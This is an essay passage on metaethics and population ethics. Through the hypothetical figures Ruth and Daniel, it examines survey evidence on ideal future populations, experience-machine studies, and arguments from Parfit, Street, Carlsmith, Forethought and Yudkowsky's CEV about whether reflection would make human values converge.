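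People who think new happy lives are good may still not want very many of them. Caviola and colleagues asked 402 people about civilisations of different sizes that would last for millions of years, with everyone living in bliss. There would be several Earth-like planets and no shortages or overcrowding. Participants preferred 10,000 inhabitants to 1,000 and, less strongly, 10 million to 1 million, but they slightly preferred 1 billion to 10 billion. Their median answer for the ideal number was 1.5 million.

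They also disagreed with each other. On the choice between 1 billion and 10 billion, the standard deviation was 1.99 on a seven-point scale, about what it would be if all seven answers were equally popular. In an earlier survey by Spears, 46 per cent of people thought a larger population was better than a smaller one with equally excellent lives. Some participants in both studies worried about overcrowding, even though Caviola and colleagues had told theirs to assume there would be none.

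Because Ruth's values are linear, she would find a future with only 1.5 million people nearly worthless. Ten billion equally happy people would be more than 6,000 times as good to her, and they would still use only a tiny part of one galaxy. But someone who slightly prefers the smaller civilisation might still think the larger one 99 per cent as good.

These answers add to the evidence from charitable giving that ordinary people's present values are more easygoing than many moral theories, at least about scale. People don't always want larger populations, partly because they care about average happiness as well as the total. In another experiment, 213 people compared 1,000 people at level 100, the best bliss imaginable, with larger populations that were less happy. They tended to prefer 100,000 people at level 90 to the 1,000, but they preferred the 1,000 to a billion people at level 50,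 even though the billion would have 500,000 times as much happiness in total. Someone who cared only about the total would value the small civilisation at 0.000002 times the large one. Someone who cared only about the average would value the large civilisation at half the small one, so this disagreement would again be one-sided.

### Life in an experience machine

Caviola and colleagues asked only about happiness and suffering, and acknowledge that people may value other things, such as artistic achievement. The best-known test of whether people do is the experience machine, a thought experiment the philosopher Robert Nozick introduced in 1974. In a later version, quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*, the machine can give you any experience you want, such as writing a great poem or bringing about world peace. While connected, you would think it was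 really happening.

If Ruth is right that only feelings matter, you should connect yourself for life unless someone else needs you. Many philosophers have assumed that most people would refuse and concluded that people value contact with reality. Daniel would agree with them.

But people might refuse for other reasons, such as disliking the idea of being wired to a machine or expecting it to break down. In *Nozick’s experience machine*, Hindriks and Douven (2018) therefore compared the machine with less artificial choices, including a pill that provides pleasant experiences and another that improves how a person functions. People may also prefer the life they already have, whatever it is like.

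The philosopher Felipe De Brigard tested this last explanation in a 2010 experiment with 72 American undergraduates. He told them that they were already in a machine and asked whether they wanted to leave. The Chronicle of Higher Education reports that 54 per cent chose reality when they knew nothing about their real lives, but only 13 per cent did when told that they were really in a maximum-security prison. If the students were divided equally among the experiment's three versions, 54 per cent was 13 students out of 24, so the true figure for such students could easily be 40 or 70 per cent.

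De Brigard concluded that people are reluctant to give up the life they know, whether it is real or simulated. If so, refusing to enter the machine is weak evidence that people value reality. But the reluctance may be reasonable, because leaving a familiar life usually means losing your friends and home, and someone can care about those without being biased towards the status quo.

*Reality Doesn't Matter* (De Brigard, 2025) adds that people already find meaning in virtual worlds such as Second Life. This doesn't help Ruth's case much, because people in Second Life spend their time with other real people. Daniel could consistently enjoy Second Life and still object to a universe of minds that only seemed to have friends. Experience-machine studies often don't make clear whether anyone else in the simulation is conscious, so people who accept the machine may be imagining something much closer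 to Daniel's ideal than to Ruth's.

The philosopher Dan Weijers tried to remove more of these distractions. In one version, the choice was for a stranger called Boris, and neither life on offer had the advantage of familiarity. Rowland reports in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine* that Weijers asked 82 people what would be best for Boris, and 54.5 per cent chose the machine. That was about 40 percentage points more than among the 79 people who considered Nozick's original version. Removing irrelevant details accounted for about 16 points, having people choose for a stranger instead of themselves accounted for another 12, and the rest came from making neither life the familiar one.

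Given the 40-point swing, the popularity of Nozick's original answer doesn't show that nearly everyone shares Daniel's values. Weijers's version doesn't show that most people share Ruth's either, since 54.5 per cent of 82 people is statistically indistinguishable from half. The results suggest that people are quite evenly divided when they try to consider only what is good for the person in the machine.

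### How far to trust the answers

Participants in these experiments had to judge situations that nobody has experienced, usually within a few minutes. In one of Caviola and colleagues' experiments, people compared a population of 4,000 at happiness level 60 with one of 6,000 at level 40. Fewer than half saw that both populations had the same total happiness. The Unjournal's anonymous second evaluator asked whether answers like these express moral intuitions or are random.

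The answers don't seem random. People who favoured the higher total in one of the comparisons with a population of 1,000 usually favoured it in the others too. The five comparisons scored 0.92 on a standard measure of consistency, where 0 means the answers are unrelated and 1 means they match perfectly.

This consistency didn't extend to questions with a different form. In another experiment, Caviola and colleagues asked whether a civilisation of 1,000 extremely happy people would be better with 1,000 more who were less happy. They also asked in general terms whether creating such people was good. The two sets of answers correlated at only 0.31, and 27 per cent of participants approved of creating such people when asked in general terms but tended to prefer the civilisations without them. These participants answered each kind of question fairly consistently, but they didn't have a settled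 view that determined their answers to both.

In two of the experiments, the researchers told some participants to follow their first reaction and others to think long and hard. In the comparisons of happy civilisations with 1,000 people at level 100, the reflective group's answers were about half a point closer to the higher total on the seven-point scale. But the reflective group's answers were also more spread out in eight of the ten comparisons, half of which were about happy populations and half about unhappy ones. Part of the extra spread may be because the reflective group's averages were closer to the middle of the scale, which leaves more room for variation on both sides.

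If longer reflection had the same effect, more people would come to value total happiness and fewer would be satisfied with a civilisation the size of Munich. Those who came to value total happiness would have more to lose if someone else chose how to use the galaxies. But a few minutes of extra thought is weak evidence of what longer reflection would do. Caviola and colleagues also warn that people may have moved towards the total only because it took more effort to calculate than the average.

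The findings about everyday values are much more reliable than those about whole futures, because researchers have repeated them with different questionnaires, languages and age groups. However, they may reflect agreement about means rather than ends. In the findings about whole futures, the divisions are more believable than the exact numbers. Some people weigh happiness and suffering equally while others don't, and people who try to set aside their attachment to a familiar life still disagree about the experience machine. But the ratios and majorities depend too much on the wording of the questions for us to know how common each view is, especially outside the United States.

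Even if a majority reliably chose the same option, we wouldn't know how much value people see in the option they reject. Two people might both choose the real life when asked about Boris, even though one values a universe of pleasant illusions at 0.9 and the other at 0.001. Researchers could measure this difference by asking about such a universe using the gambles that define a future's score.

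## Whether careful reflection would bring people's values together

Even if Ruth and Daniel find each other's universes worthless today, a thousand years of study and conversation might change their minds. Several philosophers have argued that careful reflection would lead people to agree, and some of them think the existence of moral truth depends on such agreement.

### The case for convergence

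Roderick Firth (1952), in *Ethical Absolutism and the Ideal Observer*, proposed that calling an act right means that every ideal observer would approve of it. An ideal observer knows all the non-moral facts, can vividly imagine what things are like for everyone, has no personal stake or special attachments, is consistent, and is otherwise a normal human being. If some ideal observers would approve of an act and others would condemn it, the act is neither right nor wrong on this definition.

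Firth's conditions exclude disagreements that come from ignorance, self-interest and favouritism, which may be most of the moral disagreements people have. They do little to resolve the disagreement between Ruth and Daniel, because both accept the same description of the two universes and neither wants the galaxies for themselves or their friends.

Michael Smith argued in *The Moral Problem* (1994) that you have reason to do what you would want yourself to do if you were fully rational. A fully rational person has all the relevant true beliefs and no false ones, and has revised their desires until they fit together. Smith thought that when we talk about reasons, we presuppose that all fully rational people would want the same things done in the same circumstances. Smith accepted that if they wouldn't, there would be no moral facts. The main evidence Smith offered for optimism that they would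 was that moral arguments often do end in agreement.

In *On What Matters* (2011), Derek Parfit hoped that people would come to share moral beliefs if they knew the relevant facts, understood the arguments and were free from distorting influences. He argued that the best versions of three rival traditions, Kantianism, contractualism and consequentialism, support the same principles, and he compared their defenders to people climbing the same mountain on different sides. One chapter tries to explain away Nietzsche's apparent rejection of much of what Parfit believed.

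Even if Parfit was right about the three traditions, Ruth and Daniel could both accept his theory and still disagree about whether the best outcome is a universe of bliss or an empty one. The shared principles are the ones that would make things go best if everyone followed them, and people need some view of what is good to identify those principles.

Yudkowsky has also suggested that human beings have more in common than their arguments imply. He wrote that even a psychopath would share a moral frame of reference with other people if the psychopath, once fully informed, would choose to take a pill that made them care about others. He allowed that some psychopaths might refuse the pill, so his suggestion describes what agreement would look like without settling how many people would reach it.

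### How much agreement CEV needs

Coherent extrapolated volition, Yudkowsky's proposal for a superintelligent machine, doesn't assume that people's wishes would agree. He has explained that "coherent" refers to the parts of an extrapolated wish that the machine may act on. If reflection could lead to several stable results, the machine should keep acceptable options open. If humanity's wishes proved too chaotic to extrapolate, Yudkowsky wanted the attempt to "fail visibly and safely".

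The claim that reflection would lead everyone to one ideal future is stronger than the claim that there are some things nearly everyone would want. CEV needs only the weaker claim. In 2004 Yudkowsky thought it quite unlikely that there was a single grand moral theory for everyone to find. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later statement of the proposal, gives the example that nearly all humans might want to avoid becoming paperclips, even if they disagreed about other things.

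In the original proposal, agreement is a matter of degree. A weak and confused preference held by 60 per cent of people might lose to a strong and clear one held by 10 per cent. The machine would also need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. Suppose it is 80 per cent likely that our distant future selves would value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't understand. Yudkowsky thought this might justify stopping people from destroying cheesecakes, but not encouraging them to fill their lives with it.

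If everyone were like Ruth or Daniel, the machine could probably forbid torture and filling the galaxies with paperclips, but it would find no agreed plan for what to do with the galaxies instead. The weak claim is plausible, but it does little to answer our question, because two people can agree about everything they want to avoid and still see no value in each other's ideal futures.

Agreement might also form within groups but not across humanity. Yudkowsky worried that only 20 per cent of people might care about kindness after reflection. The other 80 per cent could then agree on rules that the kind minority found appalling.

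### Why agreement so far is weak evidence

Smith's optimism relies on agreements people have already reached. Forethought replies that people have done very little moral reflection so far. If several people start from the same spot and walk ten metres, they will still be close together whichever way they go. If they walk 100 miles, two people whose directions differ by one degree will end up about 1.7 miles apart.

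Forethought also pictures reflection as a random walk across a plane, in which each step goes in a random direction. The average distance between two walkers grows with the square root of the number of steps, so after a hundred times as many steps, they are on average ten times as far apart.

In both pictures, nothing draws the walkers back together, and this matters a great deal. Suppose that before each random step, every walker moves 1 per cent of the way back towards a shared point. The average gap between two walkers then levels off at about the gap that walkers without this pull reach after 50 steps. After 10,000 steps, the walkers without the pull are about 14 times as far apart as those with it. If Ruth and Daniel each had a different point to return to, the gap between them would settle at roughly the distance between those points. So the comparison shows that people who are close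 now may not stay close, but we can't use it to predict that they will diverge without knowing whether anything pulls them together.

People also have practical reasons to agree. As Forethought points out, anyone who acts on very unusual moral views risks disapproval and may find it harder to trade or cooperate with others. Such pressure can eventually change what people sincerely believe. The Mormon Church endorsed polygamy until the US federal government put it under intense pressure. In 1890 the church's president announced a revelation against the practice, and most Mormons now disapprove of polygamy. Their agreement with other Americans is weak evidence of what either group would conclude if nobody had any power over them.

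The spread of liberal values is a more hopeful sign. Many societies have turned against slavery and accepted equal rights for women. But Forethought offers several explanations for this spread that give no reason to expect further convergence. It may have been a single wave, and different values could easily have spread instead. Liberal values may suit economies like ours, and would lose that advantage if machines did all the work. Or global trade and the fear of war may have rewarded conformity. Forethought also cites Joshua Conrad Jackson and Danila Medvedev, who found that over the past 40 years the values of Western countries have diverged from those of much of the rest of the world on matters such as divorce, homosexuality and euthanasia.

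These explanations are alternatives to the idea that good arguments persuaded people, but they don't refute it. Yet even if good arguments helped end slavery, so did the protests and rebellions of enslaved people. Ruth and Daniel disagree about which minds to create, and minds that don't yet exist can't protest or rebel.

### If there are moral facts

Forethought's main argument against convergence covers both the possibility that moral realism is true and the possibility that it is false. If it is true, people have something to converge on, and Forethought agrees that they are more likely to reach the same beliefs. But the moral facts may be very different from anything people now want, and people who discovered them might find them alien and feel no wish to act on them.

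Suppose hedonism is true and Daniel comes to believe it. Philosophers called externalists think a person can sincerely believe that something is right without being motivated to do it. If they are correct, Daniel might agree that Ruth's universe is better and still want his own. Internalists think a moral belief always brings some motivation. If internalists are correct, Daniel would start to want Ruth's universe once he believed in hedonism, but he might avoid the arguments for hedonism for that reason, as people sometimes avoid lectures about how much they ought to give to charity.

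The second possibility seems less serious than the first. Daniel can avoid a conclusion only if he foresees it and dislikes it, and someone who reflects with an open mind often can't predict what they will conclude. Forethought also gives little direct evidence that the moral truth would be alien. If the truth is mostly what remains when people drop their prejudices and think carefully about everyone's interests, many of them might be glad to follow it.

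Even a moral belief that only partly governs someone's choices can affect how they score another person's ideal. If Daniel's new belief gave him only a mild desire for Ruth's universe, he might still choose his own, but hers would no longer be worthless to him. Forethought's condition is much more demanding, since it requires most people with power both to find the correct view and to want to promote what it recommends.

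### Whether experience could pull people together

Realism can produce agreement only if something guides people towards the truth, and experience might do this. On a view that Forethought calls meta-ethical hedonism, goodness is a property of certain experiences, and people who have those experiences are directly aware of it. Pain seems to work somewhat like this, since it is hard to imagine being in agony without noticing anything bad. If bliss is similar, Daniel might only need to feel what the minds in Ruth's universe feel to recognize that it is good.

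In *On the limits of idealized values*, Carlsmith tests this idea with an imagined machine that produces bliss. People routinely come out of it believing that such bliss is the highest good. You now care more about other things, but you learn that the machine would change your mind too. You might discover how good the experience is, or you might become addicted and be happy about it. If there are no independent moral facts, Carlsmith doubts that there is an answer to which of these would have happened. A moral realist can say that there is one, but still needs a way to tell discovery from addiction, because you would feel equally convinced in either case.

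Daniel might come away from the machine believing that bliss is good in itself without becoming a hedonist, because he could believe the same of understanding and love. If his values are linear and he now finds a tenth as much value in Ruth's use of resources as in his own best use, her universe is worth 0.1 to him. They would still disagree widely, but her ideal future would no longer be worthless to him. It would remain worthless if he decided that bliss adds value only to a life that already contains understanding.

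It is less clear what would draw Ruth towards Daniel's values. She could experience discovery and friendship as vividly as he does and still say that she liked them only for the feeling. But each has to find the other's ideal future worthless, so the pair could stop being an example even if only Daniel were drawn towards Ruth's values.

If having an experience is enough to show its value, that should be true for any conscious being. This is one reason Forethought doubts the common belief that humans would converge with each other but not with aliens and AIs. It thinks it more likely that either almost nobody would converge or many humans, aliens and AIs would. This conclusion is easier to support if converging means arriving at an extremely narrow set of values. If people need only see some value in one another's ideals, similar bodies and drives could make human values close enough without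 doing the same for aliens or AIs.

### If there are no moral facts

Without moral facts, agreement has to come from the people themselves. David Sobel's *Do the Desires of Rational Agents Converge?* (1999) challenges Smith's view that it would. Making desires coherent doesn't determine which desires a person starts with. Ruth could remove every contradiction from her hedonism, and Daniel could do the same for his list of goods, but their values might remain as far apart as before.

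Forethought argues that people who agree on a theory would still have many details to settle. Two classical utilitarians may disagree about which pleasures are best, as the hedonists Ruth and Maya do. They must also decide what counts as pleasure and which physical structures produce it most efficiently. Forethought quotes Parfit's observation that satisfying an intense thirst, listening to music, solving a problem and knowing that one's child is happy have no distinctive quality in common. If pleasures are this varied, two hedonists could rank them differently without either being wrong.

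One reply is that everyone could value whatever states a mind is most strongly drawn to. Forethought answers that people already value experiences they don't find attractive in this sense, such as those that take them outside their comfort zone. Some also value things that others find unpleasant, including hard exercise and sad films. People with other theories must also decide which goods matter besides wellbeing, how to weigh them against each other, and how quickly the value of each levels off.

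People probably wouldn't all settle every detail the same way. Suppose Maya and Ruth face ten such questions and have an independent 80 per cent chance of agreeing on each. They will agree on all ten only about 11 per cent of the time. If each disagreement halves the value Maya finds in Ruth's ideal, she will get 35 per cent of her maximum on average. If each disagreement removes 99 per cent of the value, the average falls to 11 per cent, nearly all of it from cases where they agree on everything.

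Forethought's argument gives good reason to expect disagreements of this kind, but not to think that each would cause such a large loss of value. The second conclusion relies on the claim that the best uses of resources are far more valuable than nearly all others, which is much less certain. Some of Forethought's commenters have also objected that people might come to want each other's wishes to be fulfilled, which would bring their ideals closer together even if their tastes differed.

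### Open choices in how to reflect

People also have to choose rules for reflection, including how much to trust their intuitions about particular cases, how much to value simplicity, and how far they are willing to move from their present views. Byrnes's account of moral thinking gives one reason to expect that the order of a person's thoughts could affect the result.

Carlsmith compares people with an imaginary robot called Clippy, whose programmers have written "maximize paperclips" in a particular place in its code. We could make Clippy more intelligent and check that its goal had stayed the same. Human brains have no such place. Our desires, habits and beliefs are tangled together, so a person who reflects has to decide which parts to keep. In an example from *On the limits of idealized values*, Harriet wants a co-worker to suffer but wishes she didn't want this. Most people would say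 that a better Harriet would lose the cruel desire, but both the desire and the wish to be rid of it are hers, so something other than the facts has to explain why the wish should take priority.

Giving people all the relevant information may help less than it seems to. Carlsmith imagines "galaxy Joe", a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, whose ideal world consists of patterns of light bouncing between tiny flowing mirrors. Galaxy Joe says that the patterns are "kind of like happiness" but probably not conscious, and warns that creating a world of happy puppies instead would be a terrible mistake. Carlsmith can see why the puppies are good, but he can't tell whether galaxy Joe has found something precious or lost his way.

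Counting only reflection that the person endorses may not be enough, because what they endorse can depend on when we ask. Carlsmith describes a novel that contains no falsehoods or errors of logic and reliably turns its readers into egoists. An altruist who hears about the book may regard it as brainwashing, but after reading it would call it an insight. If we consult only the earlier self, nobody can discover that they were wrong about how to reflect. But almost any process could qualify if we consult only the later self, because successful brainwashing could also leave people glad it happened.

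Adding more checks has no obvious stopping point. We could ask what ten copies of Daniel would think after a thousand years, but a hundred copies with a million years might notice a mistake the ten missed. Carlsmith hopes that such processes might all eventually lead to similar results, but has no argument that they would.

Even if a person's possible future selves don't all reach the same values, they may still have much in common. Carlsmith thinks few of his future selves would want to fill the universe with helium or spend their lives eating bricks, so he can reject those aims without knowing exactly what he would value instead. This is the weak claim applied to a single person.

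If one person could reach different values depending on how they reflect, the difference between two people becomes harder to define. Suppose Ruth would become a hedonist in 70 per cent of the ways she might reflect, and would come to share Daniel's present view in the other 30 per cent. Suppose Daniel would become a hedonist in 30 per cent and keep his present view in 70 per cent. If we picked one outcome at random for each of them, they would disagree 58 per cent of the time. But two outcomes picked at random for Ruth alone would disagree 42 per cent of the time. In this example, much of the disagreement we might attribute to their different characters comes from accidents in how each of them reflects.

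### How much convergence is enough

Forethought asks whether reflection would lead to a mostly great future, meaning one worth more than 0.5. An ideal worth 0.2 to Daniel falls well short of that, but it isn't worthless to him. So someone could accept nearly all of Forethought's pessimism about convergence and still doubt that ordinary people's ideals would be worthless to each other.

In *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill put the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, at less than 1 per cent of what it could be. He raised this to between 5 and 10 per cent after considering the arguments in *Convergence and Compromise*. The figure covers many possible futures and includes the benefits of compromise, so we can't use it as an estimate of what Ruth's ideal is worth to Daniel. But it shows that someone can expect people to disagree about the best future without expecting almost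 all value to be lost.

People with easygoing values need even less agreement. Forethought mentions someone who thinks things are about as good as they can get if they and their friends and family live good lives and the future isn't terrible. This person could be happy with a huge variety of other people's ideals. Forethought suspects that few readers of its essay think this way, but they are an unusual group.

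How easygoing people become may depend on whether there is anything for their values to converge on. MacAskill expects to care strongly about how the whole cosmos is used if humans, aliens and AIs would all converge, but to end up with values closer to common sense if nobody would. This is one philosopher's guess, but if many people are similar, they would lose less from their disagreements in the cases where reflection fails to unite them. Ruth's and Daniel's ideal futures would remain worthless to each other only if both people stayed fussy and each one's future still left out something the other considers essential.

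### What long reflection has achieved among philosophers

Professional philosophers are the closest we have to a group that has reflected on these questions for a long time, and they still disagree after more than two thousand years of argument. *Philosophers on Philosophy* reports a 2020 survey of 1,785 philosophers by David Bourget and David Chalmers. About 37 per cent accepted or leaned towards virtue ethics, which focuses on good character. About 32 per cent favoured deontology, which focuses on duties and rules, and 31 per cent favoured consequentialism, the view that acts should be judged by their results. No major theory had the support of half the respondents, even though they could choose more than one.

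The philosophers agreed more about the experience machine. About 77 per cent said they wouldn't enter it, and 13 per cent said they would. Their training may have had little to do with this, since the people Weijers tested on Nozick's original version answered in much the same way. The result may therefore support Daniel less than it seems to. We also can't tell from the survey whether different details would sway philosophers as much as they swayed other people.

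Training doesn't seem to stop the way a question is presented from swaying philosophers' judgements. In *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection* (Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman, 2015), the order of moral puzzles about sacrificing one person to save several others affected philosophers' answers at least as much as other people's. Encouraging them to pause and consider different versions of a case didn't reduce the effect, and neither did expertise in the subject. This supports the worry that the course of someone's reflection can affect their conclusions, though the study tested single judgements and not a person's whole set of values.

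The survey is weaker evidence against convergence than it appears. Philosophers who favour different theories often agree about what to do, and the survey didn't ask them how much value they would find in one another's ideal futures. They also have professional reasons to disagree, since objections are easier to publish than agreement. And perhaps none of them has come close to reflecting well. Forethought quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who compares our most celebrated philosophers to dogs walking on their hind legs, because they can only just do philosophy at all.

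### Whether discussion narrows disagreement

Experiments can show what happens when people reflect together for an hour or a weekend. In *Reaching Consensus in Polarized Moral Debates*, Joaquin Navajas and colleagues (2019) asked more than 3,000 people at live events to judge controversial acts in moral scenarios, then to form groups of three and try to agree on how acceptable each act was. Groups that agreed often included someone confident in a moderate view and people who held extreme views less confidently. The moderates had the most influence on the result.

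This shows that people with opposed moral judgements can find a number they will all accept. But they may have just compromised, which is easier on a scale of acceptability than on the question of whether bliss without understanding has any value. Confident moderates may also have persuaded the others without being right.

Long discussions have brought people closer together on politics. James Fishkin and colleagues (2021), in *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?*, studied more than 500 American voters who spent a long weekend discussing immigration, health care and other issues, along with a control group that didn't take part. The Democrats and Republicans who took part moved towards each other on many of the proposals. They had balanced briefing papers and moderators, so some of the change probably came from learning facts and hearing the other side's reasons.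 This shift is good evidence that people exaggerate their disagreements, but most of these disputes were about policies, not about what is good for its own sake.

Discussion among people who already agree can have the opposite effect. *What Happened on Deliberation Day?* (David Schkade, Cass Sunstein and Reid Hastie, 2007) describes an experiment in which groups in liberal Boulder and conservative Colorado Springs separately discussed climate change, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples. Afterwards, the liberals were more liberal, the conservatives were more conservative, and members of each group agreed more with each other. If Ruth spent her thousand years among hedonists and Daniel spent his among admirers of Greek, they might both reflect sincerely and still end up further apart.

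All these discussions were short, and the participants had ordinary human knowledge and abilities. Forethought expects that superintelligent AI advisers could eventually let people explore many lines of thought, each equivalent to millions of years of reflection. The advisers could correct factual mistakes and point out errors of reasoning that people would recognise at once, so many current disagreements might disappear. But different people might choose different advisers, or ask them only how to promote the views they already hold. Daniel's adviser could tell him everything that followed from his principles, but it couldn't tell him whether he should care about bliss for its own sake until it knew which of those principles he was willing to give up.

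## Consistent people with values almost nobody shares

If Daniel can't work out what to care about from facts and careful reasoning, someone with much stranger values may not be able to either. Philosophers have invented people who know all the relevant facts, never contradict themselves, and still want things that seem absurd or monstrous. They use them to ask whether a person's ultimate values can be mistaken.

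### Pain on future Tuesdays

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) described a man with "Future Tuesday Indifference", who cares about his future in the ordinary way except that he doesn't care what happens to him on future Tuesdays. He would choose agony next Tuesday over mild pain on Monday or Wednesday. He knows that the agony will hurt as much as it would on any other day and that he will be the one feeling it. Parfit thought this preference irrational, although it involves no false belief about the pain.

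In *Interview with Derek Parfit* (1995), Parfit compared it with postponing an ordeal, which most people do even when they know the delay will make the ordeal worse. He argued that an ordeal's distance gives us no reason to put it off, because a more distant ordeal is no less painful at the time and no less ours.

Sharon Street replied in *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), which discusses "ideally coherent eccentrics", her term for people whose bizarre values fit together perfectly and rest on no factual mistake. She fills in such a person's life in detail to see whether they still seem irrational. The philosopher Richard Chappell describes two versions of her story in *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009). In the first, the man's preferences change at midnight, so on Tuesday he is horrified by the operation he scheduled for himself. His earlier and later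 selves are almost like two people in conflict.

In the second version, the man, whom Street calls Indy, is still indifferent to the pain when Tuesday comes. His mind goes through a weekly cycle, perhaps because of some odd evolutionary history, and on Tuesdays he feels as detached from pain as a Buddhist monk walking over hot coals. He has little to dread, because the pain won't bother him. Indy is peculiar, but it is no longer obvious what he is doing wrong.

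Street thinks the same is true of coherent eccentrics in general. *Constructivism, Intersubjectivity, Provability, and Triviality* summarises her view as holding that whether something is a reason for a person to act depends on that person's own normative point of view. Someone who has the facts right and whose choices follow from their values is making no mistake by their own standards, and Street thinks no further standard applies to them, whatever they value. So what matters to a person, and what they have reason to do, depends on the values they start with, and human beings have similar reasons only because they happen to start with similar values.

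Chappell objects that Indy isn't really indifferent to suffering on Tuesdays. If you locked him in a dungeon without a calendar, he could work out that it was Tuesday by noticing that pain had stopped bothering him. Chappell therefore offers him a choice between intense suffering on a Tuesday and moderate suffering on a Wednesday, both produced by an experience machine. The machine makes Tuesday's suffering feel as it would on any other day, if necessary by convincing him that it is Wednesday. If Indy chooses Wednesday, he cares about suffering on Tuesdays after all. If he chooses Tuesday, Chappell thinks he is as irrational as Parfit said.

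Chappell is right that Indy is an easier case than Parfit's man. But his verdict on the harder case relies on intuition, and Street could answer that we find the choice crazy because nearly all of us start out caring about our own suffering whenever it occurs.

### Whether Caligula is making a mistake

Allan Gibbard imagines an ideally coherent Caligula who, unlike the Roman emperor, is fully informed and perfectly consistent, and who aims to make other people suffer. Street accepts that such a person could have conclusive reasons to torture others. But everyone else's values would still give them excellent reasons to stop him.

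Some followers of Kant deny that Caligula could be coherent. As Walden describes the debate, Christine Korsgaard thinks that anyone who reasons about what to do is committed to Kant's categorical imperative, which tells people to act only on principles they could will everyone to follow. Street denies that reasoning commits people to anything so substantial. Even if Korsgaard is right, her argument gives Caligula more reason to restrain himself than it gives Ruth and Daniel to agree, since they could both respect everyone's rights and still disagree about which minds to create.

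Realists such as Parfit can grant that Caligula is coherent and say that he is ignoring reasons that exist whether or not he cares about them, such as the fact that an act will leave someone in agony, which counts against it. Parfit also argued that if there were no such objective truths, nothing would matter. In *Does Anything Really Matter?* (2016), a volume of responses to Parfit, Street agreed that there are truths about what matters and that we have some idea what they are, but she rejected the claim that we know of any that hold independently of everyone's attitudes. She argued that if there were such truths, we would have no reason to expect evolution and upbringing to have led us to them, and having the right values would be like winning a lottery.

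Chappell argues in *On Parfit on Knowing What Matters* (2018) that the lottery analogy fails. Realists can explain why our moral judgement is reliable by assuming some of those judgements. For example, they can say that pain is bad and that evolution made us dislike pain, so evolution led us to the right view of it. Street wants an explanation that assumes no moral judgements. Chappell's reply may entitle us to keep trusting our values, but Caligula could defend his own values in a similar way.

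In a more recent exchange, the philosopher Timothy Williamson answers Street that two communities with different evaluative practices can both still state mind-independent truths, and that one community's concepts may be more natural than the other's. In *Comments on Williamson Good as Usual* (2026), Justin Clarke-Doane accepts this but thinks the underlying problem is about action. If externalists are right about moral motivation, Caligula could agree that his plans are bad and carry them out anyway.

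### What the eccentrics would do with the galaxies

Parfit's man is odd only about his own pain, but suppose he took the same attitude to everyone's and could decide how to use all reachable resources. He would want everyone to be blissful from Wednesday to Monday and wouldn't care about Tuesdays. He wouldn't object to bliss on Tuesdays if it took no extra resources, so his universe might be wonderful. At worst, he would leave everyone in agony every Tuesday to save a little energy. If constant bliss is worth 1 and a day of agony cancels out w days of bliss, this worst case is worth (6 − w)/7. That is 0.71 for someone who weighs happiness and suffering equally (w = 1) and −0.93 for someone who needs 12.5 days of bliss to make up for each day of agony. It would be worthless only to people whose w is very close to 6.

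Caligula's preferred future would be bad by almost everyone's values. To him, a universe in which nobody suffers is no better than extinction, so he would give Ruth's universe a 0. Ruth would much rather have extinction than what Caligula wants, which makes his future worse than worthless to her, so this terrible conflict isn't a case of mutual worthlessness.

John Rawls described a better candidate, a man whose only pleasure is counting blades of grass. Suppose this man wanted every galaxy full of lawns, with unconscious machines to count the blades. Ruth and Daniel would both find his universe worthless, and he would value nothing in theirs except any grass they contained.

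These values are logically possible, but that doesn't show that a normal human brain could develop them. Indy needs an evolutionary history that humans don't have. An ordinary person who decided that Tuesdays didn't matter would still feel pain on Tuesday, and the pain would probably soon make them reconsider. If Byrnes is right that ideas move people only by connecting with things they already find appealing or repellent, it is hard to see why anyone would adopt Tuesday indifference. People do care about particular days, such as the Sabbath, but usually because of what they think happened then or what they believe God has commanded.

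### How to recognise a fundamental disagreement

Real people have held values that others found shocking, so they may tell us more about what a normal brain allows. But a shocking practice can come from ordinary values combined with unusual beliefs. John Doris and Alexandra Plakias (2008) use the term "defusing explanation" for an account that explains away a disagreement in this way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Psychology* considers three kinds. People may be favouring themselves, in which case they won't apply the same judgement to others in the same position. They may disagree about non-moral facts, or know the facts without vividly appreciating them. Or one side may be irrational or impaired, though we need evidence other than the disputed values to show this.

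Different circumstances can also make people seem to disagree when they don't. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one society accepts polygamy and another condemns it, but both judgements might follow from the same basic principles applied to different conditions. Here, a disagreement counts as fundamental if it would remain after all these corrections.

### Hopi children and their birds

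The philosopher Richard Brandt noticed that anthropologists seldom recorded enough about people's factual beliefs to settle such questions, so he did his own fieldwork among the Hopi of the American Southwest and published it in 1954. He learned that children sometimes caught birds, tied them to strings and played with them so roughly that few lived long. One man told him, "Sometimes they get tired and die. Nobody objects to this."

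Brandt looked for a belief that would explain this attitude and couldn't find one. The people he interviewed didn't think animals were incapable of feeling pain, or that the birds would get a reward in an afterlife. He concluded that the Hopi and white Americans had a "basic difference of attitude".

Michele Moody-Adams objects that practices have meanings specific to their culture, so an outsider can't be sure that both sides are judging the same thing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that if this problem couldn't be overcome, nobody could use such evidence to show that people fundamentally agree, either. That is fair, but the evidence is also doubtful because an interviewer would find it hard to tell whether someone who knows that a bird feels pain has ever vividly imagined that pain. Many white Americans who would have objected to the children's game also ate chicken, so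 the two groups' attitudes to animals may have been closer than they looked.

Even if the difference was fundamental, it was fairly small. Nothing Brandt reported suggests that his informants' ideal futures, given their values at the time, would have lacked happiness, love or knowledge. They didn't want birds to suffer, and if the children had liked toy birds just as much, they would have lost nothing by switching to toys. An outsider who cared about animals would probably find such a future flawed. If it contained vast numbers of suffering animals that nobody thought worth helping, the outsider could even consider it bad overall, but it would still contain things the outsider valued.

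### Honour and death in battle

The *Prose Edda*, a thirteenth-century Icelandic book of Norse myths, describes a warrior's ideal future. Men who die in battle go to Valhalla, where they fight each other every day, recover from their wounds and feast together in the evening. The book dates from about two centuries after Iceland became Christian, so it may not match what earlier warriors believed.

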